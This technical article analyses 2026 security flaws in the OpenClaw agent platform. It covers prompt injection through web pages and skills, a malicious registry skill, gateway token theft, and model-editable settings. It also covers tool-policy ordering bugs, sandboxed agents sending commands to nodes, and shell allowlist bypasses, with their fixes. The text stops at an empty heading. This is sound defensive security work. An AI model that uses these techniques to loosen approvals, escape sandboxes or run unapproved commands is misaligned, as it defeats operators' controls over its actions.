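# Security flaws in AI agent platforms that bypass policies and override host controls

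## How an agent platform acts on a host and which rules constrain it

An AI agent platform is software that connects a large language model to tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a mail account, and carries out the actions the model requests. The model only produces text. When that text includes a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, the platform runs the tool, usually with all the rights of the operator, the person or organisation that installed the platform. The host is the computer on which commands run and files change. Operators use the platform's own rules to limit what the model can do: lists of permitted senders and commands, approval prompts, and sandboxes, which are restricted environments meant to keep an agent's actions away from the rest of the host. In 2026 researchers found many ways around such rules, a large number of them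 in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By early January 2026 he was calling it Clawdbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained about its trademark, so he renamed the software Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw a few days later. In February he joined OpenAI and announced that a non-profit foundation would look after the software. People mostly talk to OpenClaw through messaging services such as Telegram or Signal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 more than 360,000 users had starred the project on the code-hosting site GitHub, making it the sixth most-starred project there.

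OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the default installation as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, with the sandbox off and commands running on the host without prompts. These defaults matter when assessing almost every flaw in OpenClaw's command rules, because a way around the list of permitted commands harms only operators who had set up such a list. Under the defaults, a manipulated model could run the command without a bypass.

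### One request, from message to command

Pirch and colleagues trace a harmless example in which a user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. Suppose she sends the request over Telegram and lets the agent run commands on her own computer, but has tightened the rules for those commands.

A channel adapter, the part of OpenClaw that handles one messaging service, receives a message and looks up the sender in an allowlist of permitted senders. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the project's guide to its own trust model, an unknown sender by default gets a pairing code that lasts an hour, and the agent ignores that sender until the operator approves the code. This check depends on identifying senders reliably. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) found thirteen reported flaws in which an adapter matched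 senders by a name they could change. On Nextcloud Talk, an attacker with an ordinary account could give the agent orders by setting their display name to a permitted person's identifier. The maintainers removed the name matching and kept the matching on permanent account identifiers. For Telegram, they also wrote a repair tool that converts usernames in existing allowlists to numeric identifiers, so that operators' existing contacts would not be locked out.

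The message then joins a queue in the gateway, OpenClaw's central server, which authenticates callers and passes requests between the platform's parts. The gateway itself maintains the Telegram connection. Everything else has to connect to the gateway: the operator's desktop app, the command-line client, and any node, meaning an OpenClaw process on a machine that executes commands sent by the gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a caller must present a device identity and sign a random challenge. The operator must approve new devices, although the gateway can automatically approve connections from its own machine. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from that machine.

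Next, the platform assembles the context, which is the text the model receives. It contains the agent's identity and preferences, remembered facts such as the user's city, descriptions of the available tools and skills (installable packages of instructions, sometimes with code), written safety guidance, the earlier conversation and the new message. The model answers with a tool call to a weather service. The platform parses the call, runs the tool, appends the forecast to the context and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the platform reaches its step limit.

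Before any tool runs, the platform checks it against the tool policy, which is the operator's list of tools that this agent may use. The weather tool passes. To build the spreadsheet, the model calls the command tool to run a short script, which brings the request close to the host. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* warns that switching off the tools that write files does not make the agent harmless, because commands can also create, edit and delete files.

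The command tool can be set to refuse all commands, run only those on an allowlist, ask a human about commands not on the list, pass those commands to a second model for review, or run everything, which is the default. The allowlist matches a program by its name or location on disk and, if the operator wishes, by a pattern for its arguments. Our operator has chosen the mode that asks a human, and the script's interpreter is not on her allowlist, so she gets an approval prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, her approval covers the exact arguments, the working directory and, where OpenClaw can identify one, the script file. If the file changes between her approval and the launch, the platform refuses to run it. This guards against a check-to-use race, in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used. The policy is set both in the platform's settings and in a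 file on the executing machine, and the stricter of the two applies.

A tool call may also carry environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts and that can change how it behaves. An environment filter rejects variables that would change where the system looks for programs or load extra code into them. The script then runs directly on the host. The sandbox is an alternative to this route, since OpenClaw's approvals apply only to commands that run on the host. If our operator had turned on the sandbox and left commands to run there, the script would have started inside a container, which by default has no network access, a read-only system directory and no administrator rights. The output goes back into the model's context, and the gateway sends a short confirmation to Telegram. With the settings as installed, the script would have passed from the model's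 output to her command line with little checking beyond the environment filter.

### Instructions to the model and checks in code

The safety guidance in the context works quite differently from the command allowlist. Pirch and colleagues point out that the guidance files only steer the model's output, and that later text can override them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an attacker's instructions in data that the model reads, which causes the model to follow them. In the weather example, the forecast page could contain a sentence that asks for the user's private files. The model receives the page and the user's request as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell data from instructions.

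OpenClaw puts markers around outside content and removes character sequences that could be mistaken for the boundary of a system message, which makes some attacks harder. The project's own guide still calls prompt guardrails "soft guidance" and assigns hard enforcement to tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and sender allowlists. Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as completely untrusted, because making models resistant to such manipulation seems infeasible for the foreseeable future. That forecast is open to doubt, since OpenClaw's guide recommends the newest and strongest models for agents with tools because they resist better, and resistance may well keep improving. Even so, checks in code are justified as long as the model sometimes fails and an attacker can try more than once.

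A check written in code works regardless of what the model outputs, as long as every path to the action passes through it. Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor. Classically, it must always be invoked, be impossible for whatever it governs to alter, and be small enough to verify, and OpenClaw has trouble meeting each of these requirements.

An agent can invoke the same operation in several ways, so a single check may not cover them all. On a conventional operating system, as Pirch and colleagues note, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through one system call, and a check there covers nearly everything. An agent can read the same file with a file tool, any of several commands, or a program supplied by a skill. Some paths within the command tool also miss some checks. For example, OpenClaw has an optional setting that requires approval whenever a command passes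 program code directly to an interpreter, but its documentation describes two situations, both involving sessions with full permissions, in which the gateway skips the code that would detect this. The behaviour is intentional, but an operator who turned the setting on and looked no further could easily believe that it always applied.

Alteration is a problem because OpenClaw gives the model a tool for changing the platform's settings. According to an advisory in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, the guard on that tool relied on a hand-maintained list of protected settings, and the developers added settings faster than they extended the list. A prompt-injected model with access to the tool could therefore make lasting changes to settings that governed command execution and network traffic. The platform now lets the model change only a short list of low-risk settings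 and refuses all other changes. This is an example of failing closed, which means refusing an action when the check cannot reach a clear decision.

Pirch and colleagues observe that many agent platforms of this type run the model's loop, tool execution, memory and file access in one application with one level of trust. In OpenClaw, plugins run inside the gateway's own process. Anyone verifying the checks would have to read all of that code, plus any plugins the operator had added.

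The maintainers don't claim to meet this standard. In their guide, they describe command approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent, concede that approvals cannot account for every way an interpreter loads code, and recommend sandboxes and separate machines where a strong boundary matters. They also close reports of successful prompt injection that show no bypass of policy, authentication or sandbox. This seems a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since otherwise every trick that worked on a model would count as a flaw in OpenClaw, but it means that security depends entirely on the checks in code.

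### Where an attacker starts

The easiest position for an attacker to obtain is control over text that the agent reads. The attacker needs no account and no access to the host, only a place to put text that will reach the context, such as a web page, an email or an attachment. The routes can be obscure. Suwansathit and colleagues list flaws in which Slack channel descriptions, error log headers, link names and folder names entered the context without anyone having considered that they might contain instructions. The attacker gains the use of whatever actions the remaining rules allow the model to take.

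The operator has to choose to install a skill. Once it is installed, OpenClaw loads its instructions at the start of a session and gives them the same standing as the operator's own. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw installed skills without verifying a signature or a checksum. A skill can also include its own programs.

An attack can also come from a low-privilege caller, a person or program that may send the platform some requests but wants to do more than its permissions allow. OSV's *OpenClaw's system.run env override filtering allowed dangerous helper-command pivots* describes a case in which a caller who could run commands and set their environment variables could make a permitted tool start a different program, defeating the purpose of the allowlist. OpenClaw's filter let the dangerous variables through until the developers fixed it in version 2026.3.7. It is debatable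 how much this kind of caller matters in OpenClaw, because the project's guide treats anyone who holds the gateway's shared password or token as a full operator. A caller has low privileges only where the platform has issued narrower ones. A misled model is in a similar position, since it also sends requests and is supposed to have limits.

Finally, the attacker may already control a process inside the sandbox and look for a way out. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an early flaw that allowed this. OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without checking them, because the developers assumed that only the operator would write them. An attacker who could influence the settings, for instance through a malicious plugin, could make Docker's control channel available inside the container. A process there could then use the channel to start a new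 container with access to the host's entire disk. Isolation depended entirely on Docker's defaults until OpenClaw added a 208-line module that rejects such settings.

An attacker can move from one position to another. For example, a sentence on a web page may lead the model to run a program in the sandbox, where the attack continues.

### The yahoofinance skill

In early 2026 someone published a skill called "yahoofinance" on ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills. It was presented as a tool for fetching stock data, but according to Suwansathit and colleagues, it had no financial function. Its instructions required the user to first install a helper program with a name resembling OpenClaw's, and gave separate directions for Windows and macOS.

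Once the skill was in the context, the model passed these directions on to the user as though they were an ordinary prerequisite. A user who followed them on Windows downloaded an archive of what appeared to be encrypted data and a loader from a different location. On macOS, the directions led to a web page with a command that displayed a legitimate-looking address while it fetched and ran a script from somewhere else. In both cases, the attacker got code running on the user's machine. The skill's files contained nothing executable, so a registry that scanned them for malicious programs would have found none.

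None of the rules in the weather example affected this attack. The user was a permitted sender, so the gateway had no reason to block her. The model needed no tool call to repeat some text, so the tool policy, command allowlist, approval prompt and environment filter did not apply. A sandbox would not have contained the program either, because the user started it herself. The paper's abstract describes the malicious program as executing entirely within the model's context, which is misleading because a person runs it in the paper's own step-by-step account. The paper reconstructs the mechanism but does not establish how many people fell for it. The attempt was hardly isolated, since Pirch and colleagues cite a count by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, of hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

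The failed assumption here was that whatever an operator installs reflects what the operator wants. A better command allowlist would not have helped, because the check would have to happen at installation. OpenClaw now lets operators supply their own program to examine each skill or plugin before installation and block it if necessary. This check is enforced in code, but its value depends on what the operator's program can detect, and a malicious page of plausible instructions with a link is difficult to tell from a legitimate one.

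### Advisories, CVE numbers and CVSS scores

A user reported the yahoofinance skill through an ordinary GitHub issue. Flaws in OpenClaw's own code usually lead to a security advisory, a published notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 of these advisories by mid-April 2026. GitHub gives each advisory an identifier that begins with GHSA. A flaw may also receive a CVE number, a public identifier that stays the same across databases, vendors and news reports.

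CVSS rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on a short list of answers about the attack and its effects. OSV's *Host exec environment overrides miss proxy, TLS, Docker, and Git TLS controls* (2026) describes a gap in OpenClaw's environment filter, identified by a GHSA identifier and the number CVE-2026-41330. Under CVSS version 3.1, the entry classifies the attack as a simple one that requires local access and low privileges but no action by another person. It lists limited harm to the secrecy and integrity of data and none to availability, for a score of 4.4, or medium. The same flaw scores 4.8 under version 4.0, which separates harm to the flawed software from harm to other systems behind it.

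These scores are hard to apply to agent platforms. The privileges rating is based on the attacker's level of access, but when a web page misleads a model, the attacker has no account and the model acts with whatever rights the operator gave it. A scorer could reasonably choose "none" or "low", and the choice would change the score. The base score also does not reflect how many operators had turned on the rule that failed.

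## Callers who could change OpenClaw's approvals and settings

OpenClaw stores its approvals, tool policy and sandbox settings as ordinary data, and the gateway changes them on request. An attacker who can make such a request can loosen the rules and then run a command that the new rules permit. Several flaws in early 2026 let outside attackers or misled models do this. Two other flaws bypassed the rules without changing them. In one, OpenClaw added tools to an agent's list after applying the tool policy. In the other, a sandboxed agent could send its commands to a machine outside the sandbox. Making the rules stricter doesn't stop a caller who can rewrite them, and preventing such changes doesn't help when the rules never apply to a tool or machine in the first place.

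### A link that exposed the gateway token

Operators manage OpenClaw through a web page called the Control UI, which stores the gateway token, the secret that identifies a caller to the gateway as the operator. Until the end of January 2026, the page accepted the gateway's address from the link that opened it. Steinberger explained in his advisory on the flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that the page connected to this address on loading, without validating it, and sent it the stored token (reported in The Hacker News, *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link*, 2026). An attacker could therefore obtain the token by getting an operator to open a link containing the attacker's address.

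The security company depthfirst found the flaw with an automated code auditor, and another person reported it independently. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces it to three pieces of code in separate files. One saved the address from the link, another connected as soon as the page had applied its settings, and the third put the token into the connection's first message. Each is harmless if the operator chose the address, which the developers had assumed was always the case.

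According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GitLab's vulnerability database, an attacker with the token could change settings including the sandbox configuration and tool policies. The researcher at depthfirst did so in practice, using the token's permissions to administer the gateway and manage approvals. One request switched off the approval prompts, another moved command execution from the container to the host, and a third ran a command. The gateway accepted all of these requests from an operator by design, so the attack needed no flaw in the approval code or the container. According to depthfirst, OpenClaw prompted before dangerous commands by default at the time, whereas the documentation described earlier has commands running without prompts. On an installation with neither prompts nor a sandbox, the attacker could have run the command without the first two requests.

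Most people ran the gateway so that it accepted connections only from their own machine. This did not stop an attacker elsewhere from using a stolen token, because the attack went through the victim's browser, which runs on that machine. According to the advisory, the browser makes the outgoing connection that carries the token to the attacker. depthfirst explains how the attacker then gets back in. Browsers normally prevent a page from one site from interacting freely with another site, under the same-origin policy. They do not apply this policy to WebSocket connections, the two-way channels that OpenClaw's gateway uses. The server has to check which site a connection comes from, and OpenClaw's server did not. A malicious page could therefore use the victim's browser to open a local connection to the victim's gateway and present the stolen token.

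An attacker without an account could exploit the flaw if a Control UI user visited a malicious page. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253*, the official record, classifies the attack as requiring user action but no privileges, and scores it 8.8 (high). Versions up to 2026.1.24-1 were vulnerable. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, by making the Control UI ask the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting.

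This blocks the easy way to get the token, although a user can still be persuaded to confirm. depthfirst describes only the confirmation prompt and does not say whether the maintainers also added the missing check on the connecting site. If they did not, a token obtained another way would have remained usable through a victim's browser. The company also advised users who suspected a leak to replace their tokens, since upgrading alone does not invalidate a stolen token.

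The theft was so damaging because one credential both ran commands and removed the restrictions on them. Permission to act should not include permission to edit the policy that governs the action. This principle is hard to apply to a control panel because operators need somewhere to edit the policy, and OpenClaw's documentation directs them to the Control UI to change stored approvals on the gateway or on a node. The panel could still require a second proof of identity before loosening a rule. OpenClaw applies the stricter of the platform's policy and the executing machine's, but this adds little protection if a single stolen token can edit both.

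### From a tool call to the stored approvals

Suwansathit and colleagues analysed another route to the gateway token, one that starts with the agent. They describe three flaws that together lead from a tool call to control of the host. They worked from the code changes that fixed each flaw and do not report testing the whole chain on a live installation.

Two of the flaws let a request supply the gateway's address. One was in the code for outgoing messages, and the other was in the tool through which a model contacts the gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) describes the consequence only as outgoing connections to targets the user chooses. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the gateway client authenticates as it connects, so a single attempted connection to an attacker's server exposes its token. The developers had relied on convention to keep the address safe, with no code to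 enforce it. The outgoing-message code now ignores a supplied address and uses the configured one. The tool now refuses to connect unless the address is on the local machine with the configured port or is a remote gateway the operator has set up. GitLab's entry links to release 2026.2.14.

The remaining flaw let anyone with a token edit the approvals stored on a node. The gateway has a general function that forwards requests to nodes, and its list of permitted requests included reading and replacing a node's stored approvals. An attacker with the token could add a program to the node's allowlist and wait for the agent to run it, or run it directly. OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): block node.invoke exec approvals* removes both requests from the list and directs callers to a separate set of functions for managing approvals. Its test logs in with the operator.write permission, which is narrower than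 full administration, and confirms that an attempt to replace the approvals never reaches the node. Before the change, a caller with only this permission could therefore rewrite the policy meant to restrain it. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the flaw to an assumption that anyone allowed to run commands on a node should also be allowed to change the rules for those commands.

The paper cites the wrong advisories for two flaws. For the agent tool's address flaw, it cites GHSA-g8p2, which covers the Control UI leak (CVE-2026-25253); the correct advisory is GHSA-g6q9. For the editable approvals, it cites GHSA-gv46, which covers a related flaw with a different mechanism and different fixes.

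Averlon's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* reproduces the text of that advisory. When an operator approves a command, the gateway marks the approval by adding internal fields to the request it sends to the node. The gateway also used to forward any such fields that the caller had written, and the node accepted them as proof of approval. A caller could therefore fake an approval without changing a stored rule. Since version 2026.2.14, the gateway has removed these fields from incoming requests. It adds them back only if it finds an approval record that matches the request and belongs to the same device, so one client cannot reuse another's approval. It also forwards only a fixed list of parameters, which should prevent the same mistake with internal fields that developers add later.

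All versions before 2026.2.14 had this flaw. Averlon lists it as critical, with the maximum score of 10. That score is hard to reconcile with the claim by Suwansathit and colleagues that the chain combines flaws of individually moderate severity, although the mistaken identifiers make their claim difficult to test.

### Whether the chain is unauthenticated

In their abstract, Suwansathit and colleagues call the result "a complete unauthenticated remote code execution path". The attacker starts without a password or an account, but must first cause a tool call that names the attacker's server, for example with a prompt injection on a web page that the agent reads. Every later step uses the stolen token and passes the gateway's authentication. The advisory for GHSA-gv46 likewise describes the attacker as an authenticated client, and OSV's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026), the record for the same flaw,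 classifies the attack as requiring low privileges.

A remote attacker can't directly reach a gateway that accepts only local connections, even with a valid token. In the Control UI attack, the attacker reached it through the victim's browser. In the paper's chain, the token leaves through the agent, and the attacker then simply connects to the gateway. This works if the operator has exposed the gateway to a network or the attacker has some other foothold on the machine.

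The chain would be more fairly described as remote code execution by an attacker who starts without credentials but can influence a tool call and reach the gateway. Influencing a tool call is a modest requirement, but an attacker who can do it may not need the chain, because under the default settings the same misled model could run the program directly. The chain is more useful against an operator who has restricted the command tool but left the gateway tool available. It also gives the attacker a token that keeps working after the model starts other tasks.

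An operator who thinks mainly about commands can easily overlook the call that leaks the token. The call starts no program and edits no file, so a command allowlist does not apply to it.

### Chat commands with more rights than the sender

A platform with separate permissions has to check them on every path to the same function. OpenClaw required a specific permission to approve a waiting command. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026), a caller with only operator.write could get around this by sending OpenClaw's built-in approval command in a chat message. The platform ran the chat command through an internal client with higher privileges than the sender, so it never checked whether the sender had permission to approve.

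OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes the same flaw in a chat command that edits the lists of permitted senders. Callers with operator.write can send chat messages by design, and the command saved their changes without rechecking their permissions, even though changing the same settings directly required administrator rights. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.3.24.

Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In both cases the developers had written a correct check that required a higher permission to edit policy. Even so, callers with permission to send messages could also approve commands and admit new senders. The operator had deliberately limited these callers' access, for example by giving a paired device a narrow token. Neither flaw would have weakened the security of an installation with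 one user and one all-powerful token.

### Settings the model could change

The model has a tool, available only in the owner's sessions, for changing OpenClaw's settings. The guard on this tool also needed a repair before the one already described. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-45001, lists settings that the guard did not cover, including the sandbox policy, the choice of active plugins, the gateway's authentication and encryption, the limits on network requests and the protections for the file system. All versions before 2026.4.20 had the flaw.

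An attacker needed a prompt-injected model and a session with access to the tool. The maintainers stress that the flaw did not let an unauthenticated caller compromise the gateway remotely. The conditions are still not hard to meet, since an owner who asks the agent to summarise a malicious web page may supply both. The restriction to owners also depends on OpenClaw recognising them correctly, which it failed to do in one of the flaws in the Claw Chain attack. Because the changes lasted, one successful injection could weaken the rules for every later session.

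In version 2026.4.20, the maintainers extended the guard to more settings. They also covered two ways around it, changing an individual agent's settings and changing a single entry in a list. The guard still relied on a hand-maintained list, which failed almost at once (CVE-2026-45006). Version 2026.4.23 replaced that list with a short allowlist. According to OSV, the allowlist covers only some prompt and model settings and the rules for when the agent responds to mentions.

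The severity ratings for these two flaws are hard to reconcile. The advisory for CVE-2026-45001 rates it 6.0 (medium) under CVSS version 4.0. *CVE-2026-45001* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats that score and adds one of 7.1 (high) under version 3. The advisory for CVE-2026-45006 rates that flaw 8.8. It classifies the attacker as having low privileges, while the advisory for CVE-2026-45001 classifies an attacker in the same position, also acting through a misled model, as having none.

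Some of the gap in ratings comes from the consequences, since the later advisory includes settings for command execution and credential forwarding. The maintainers also defend the higher rating on principle, arguing that although the tool may be reserved for owners, OpenClaw's design does not trust the model, and the guard is the explicit boundary between the model and the operator. This argument seems right, and it applies equally well to CVE-2026-45001. An operator who patched only flaws rated high would have fixed one failure of the guard and left the other.

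### Tools added after the policy filter

CVE-2026-44998 let tools bypass the operator's tool policy without anyone changing a rule. OpenClaw assembles a list of tools for an agent and removes those the policy forbids. Some tools come from bundled servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents, or the Language Server Protocol (LSP), through which code editors get information about a program. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) explains that OpenClaw could add these tools after filtering the core tools, so tools the policy forbade stayed available to the model.

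The flaw affected every kind of tool restriction an operator might have set, including allowlists, denylists, tools reserved for owners, and the separate policies for sandboxed agents and subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). For example, an operator might have limited an agent that reads strangers' messages to a web search tool. The agent could still have had a bundled tool that reads source code, and a stranger could have sent a message that got the model to use it.

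The flaw affected only operators who had configured a bundled source of tools and set a policy that should have excluded one of those tools. Without such a policy, the tools were supposed to be available anyway. The tool list changed between the check and its use, as in a check-to-use race, but the attacker didn't have to time anything because the code performed the steps in the wrong order on every run. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44998* (2026) misleadingly describes attackers as appending the restricted tools. The platform added them itself, and an attacker only had to get the model to call one.

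All versions before 2026.4.20 were affected. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37328* reports that the repaired version applies the complete policy to the bundled tools before merging them with the others, both in ordinary runs and during compaction, when the platform condenses a long conversation. The later check is the right repair, provided that nothing adds tools after it. OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) rates the severity 4.8 (medium) under CVSS 4.0, while INCIBE lists 2.3 (low) under the same version and 5.4 under version 3. None of these scores can reflect what the bundled tool does, and a tool that looks up a function's definition poses a much smaller risk than one that writes files.

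GitLab's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf* (2026), published in July, describes a similar problem with a local entry point through which bundled MCP tools can start new sessions. OpenClaw had a denylist for command execution through this entry point, but a new session could start without the denylist. An attacker needed access to the entry point, so the flaw mattered mainly where people with different levels of trust shared a gateway. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf*, version 2026.5.12 contains the fix.

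### A sandboxed agent that chose another machine

OpenClaw can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, on the gateway's own machine or on a connected node. depthfirst's attack used the stolen token to change the stored setting for this choice. With CVE-2026-42434, an agent could override the setting without changing it by naming a node as the destination in an individual tool call. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, which reproduces the advisory, explains that the platform then sent the command to the node even if the operator had confined the agent to the sandbox. The command bypassed the sandbox, which itself worked as intended.

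The attacker needed influence over a sandboxed agent with access to the command tool, and a connected node that could execute commands. Nodes are often the machines an operator most wants to protect, such as a personal laptop connected to a gateway on a rented server. An operator who turned on the sandbox because the agent reads untrusted material could therefore still have exposed the laptop to that material.

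The flaw affected only versions from 2026.4.5 to before 2026.4.10. The narrow range suggests that a change in 2026.4.5 introduced it by accident. Since 2026.4.10, the platform has blocked requests from sandboxed agents to run commands on remote nodes. The check now covers where a command will run as well as what the command is. More generally, Suwansathit and colleagues propose applying a single policy check to every request to a node, taking into account who or what started the request. Such a check could have caught this flaw, because the request came from an agent that the operator had confined. It would not have helped with the bundled tools, many of which never need a node.

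INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42434* (2026), published some weeks after the fix, lists scores of 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.8 under version 3, both high. GCVE's *GHSA-736r-jwj6-4w23* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which rates the flaw as seriously harming the integrity of OpenClaw and other systems but not the confidentiality of data. That is hard to accept, since a program that can run commands on someone's laptop can usually read the files there too. The harm would have depended on the node's own approvals, which should still have applied to the command. These gave operators a second barrier if they had set the node to refuse unlisted commands, but not if they had relied on the sandbox and left the node at its default settings.

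## Commands that passed OpenClaw's allowlist and ran as something else

When an operator sets a node to refuse unlisted commands, OpenClaw must predict from each command's text how the shell will interpret it. A shell is the program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs. According to OpenClaw's documentation, commands usually run in the operator's own shell, or in PowerShell on Windows. In February 2026, researchers found several kinds of command that OpenClaw interpreted incorrectly, so programs the operator had never permitted could run without a prompt. The flaws affected only operators who had turned on the allowlist.

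### How OpenClaw checked a command

A shell lets people chain several commands on one line or feed the output of one into the next, so OpenClaw first split the line into separate commands, each of which had to pass. For each command, it identified the program, found its file on disk and compared it with the allowlist. An allowlist entry that gives a file's location can contain wildcards. According to OpenClaw's guide to approvals, an entry that is just a program name matches only when the shell finds the program by searching its usual directories.

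A few simple text filters, which OpenClaw calls safe bins, needed no allowlist entry. One counts words, for instance, and another prints the first lines of a text. These filters should process only text that another command passes to them and never open files themselves. OpenClaw also checked their options, the settings that follow a program's name, and required each program's file to be in a trusted directory.

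An operator who got a prompt for an unlisted command could allow it once or always. Choosing "always" added an entry to the allowlist, and later commands that matched the entry ran without a prompt.

This procedure is safe only if the checker's interpretation of every command it accepts matches what the shell and the programs then do, including which programs run, from which files and with which options. A checker that can't interpret many commands can still be safe, as long as it rejects them.

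GitLab's *OpenClaw exec approvals* (2026) describes an early case in which the command that ran differed from the one OpenClaw had checked. OpenClaw checked a text filter's arguments as typed, but the shell then replaced wildcards and variables in them with file names. As a result, a filter that was not supposed to open files could read any file the agent's account could read. OpenClaw now makes the shell treat these arguments as literal text.

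### Line breaks, bundled programs and abbreviated options

Shells let people continue a long command on a second line by ending the first with a backslash. The shell deletes the backslash and the line break, then joins the text on either side. Inside double quotes, according to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw's checker treated the pair as an ordinary escaped character. This mismatch could hide a nested command, which a shell runs so that it can insert the output into the outer command. The maintainers had already blocked nested commands inside double quotes, a fix that GitLab's *OpenClaw has an exec allowlist bypass via command substitution/backticks inside double quotes* (2026) links to release 2026.2.2. But with a suitably placed line break, the checker treated the nested command as text for a permitted program to print, and the shell ran it.

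GCVE's *OpenClaw's system.run allowlist bypass via shell line-continuation command substitution* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory on CVE-2026-28460. To exploit this flaw, an attacker had to influence a command that the agent requested, for example through prompt injection, and the allowlist had to contain a suitable outer program. The flaw affected operators who used the allowlist and had prompts only for unlisted commands, or no prompts. Since version 2026.2.22, OpenClaw has refused any command that contains such a line continuation. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could protect themselves by requiring a prompt for every command.

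The next bypass, CVE-2026-22175, involved BusyBox and Toybox. Each is a single program file containing many small tools, including a shell, and the word after the program's name selects the tool. When an operator chose "always" for a command that used the bundled shell, OpenClaw stored the location of the whole file. Later commands could then run anything through that shell, according to GCVE's *OpenClaw's exec allow-always can be bypassed via unrecognized multiplexer shell wrappers* (2026). An attacker could exploit the flaw only after such an approval. Version 2026.2.23 looks for the program inside the command and stores nothing if it can't identify one safely.

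That repair, released in version 2026.2.23, was incomplete. According to the advisory for CVE-2026-43530, which Corgea reproduces, BusyBox and Toybox could still obscure which tool would run in versions from 2026.2.23 and before 2026.4.12. This weakened the link between an approval and the command it covered. OpenClaw now treats both programs as opaque and refuses to tie an approval to unsafe uses of them.

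OpenClaw's allowlist check did not account for abbreviated option names. Operators could add `sort`, which puts lines in order, to the safe bins. One of its options starts an external helper program, as GitLab's *OpenClaw's non-default safeBins sort configuration can bypass intended allowlist approval constraints* (2026) reports, so the maintainers put it on a list of forbidden options. But the GNU version of `sort`, which most Linux systems use, accepts a shortened option name if it matches only one option. OpenClaw compared names exactly and let through long options it did not recognise, so a shortened form of the forbidden option passed the check, and `sort` expanded it to the full name.

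According to OSV's *OpenClaw's tools.exec.safeBins sort long-option abbreviation bypass can skip exec approval* (2026), the attack worked only if the operator used the allowlist, had prompts for unlisted commands and had added `sort`, which is not on the default list. Version 2026.2.23 expands abbreviations before checking them and refuses unknown or ambiguous options.

VulnCheck, a company that assigns CVE numbers, gives the line-break flaw a score of 6.0 (medium) in *OpenClaw < 2026.2.22*, although exploiting it required no unusual addition to the safe bins. The abbreviation flaw, which did require one, scores 8.7 (high). It also has two CVE numbers. One is in NVD's *CVE-2026-28363 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, and the other is in Lutra Security's *OpenClaw 2026.2.22-2 < 2026.2.23* (2026). The Lutra entry lists the flaw as starting with version 2026.2.22-2, while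 the maintainers' advisory includes every earlier version. An operator on an older release who looked up only the CVE number in the Lutra entry would wrongly conclude that the flaw did not apply.

### Wrapper programs and writable directories

Wrapper programs start another program under changed conditions, such as a time limit or different environment variables. When a command begins with a wrapper, OpenClaw has to check the program inside it. Before version 2026.2.22, it failed to do this for some chains that combined a wrapper with a shell. GCVE's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.22* (2026) records under CVE-2026-27566 that a command could satisfy an allowlist entry while running a program that was not on the list. The attacker needed to influence a command and find an entry that its outer part would match. The fix makes the checker unwrap these chains.

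VulnCheck scores this flaw 7.1 because it assumes no confidential data is exposed, while NVD assumes serious exposure and scores it 8.8. NVD's assumption is more convincing because commands can usually read files. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in March.

OpenClaw can look past only the wrappers its developers know about. In late March the maintainers published an advisory about `script`, a standard utility that records terminal sessions and can start other programs. It was missing from OpenClaw's list of wrappers, so an "always" approval for one command wrapped in `script` could be saved as approval for the utility itself, according to OSV's *OpenClaw has a gateway exec allowlist allow-always bypass via unregistered /usr/bin/script wrapper* (2026).

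In CVE-2026-32009, OpenClaw accepted a safe bin if its file was in a trusted directory, and the default list included directories where package managers install software. The operator's own account can often write to these directories. An attacker with write access could place a program there under the name of a safe bin, and OpenClaw would run it without a prompt. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.1.21 < 2026.2.19* describes an earlier way to get the same result, in which an attacker changed where the gateway searched for programs.

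An attacker who can write to such a directory already has some foothold on the host, so the maintainers' advisory, as OSV reproduces it, rates the flaw as medium severity. The flaw could still matter on an installation that let the agent write files freely but restricted its commands, because the agent could use its write access to get around those restrictions. Since version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw by default trusts only two system directories. Operators who install their text tools through a package manager must add the package manager's directory themselves, which brings back the old risk for that directory.

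### What a stored approval covers

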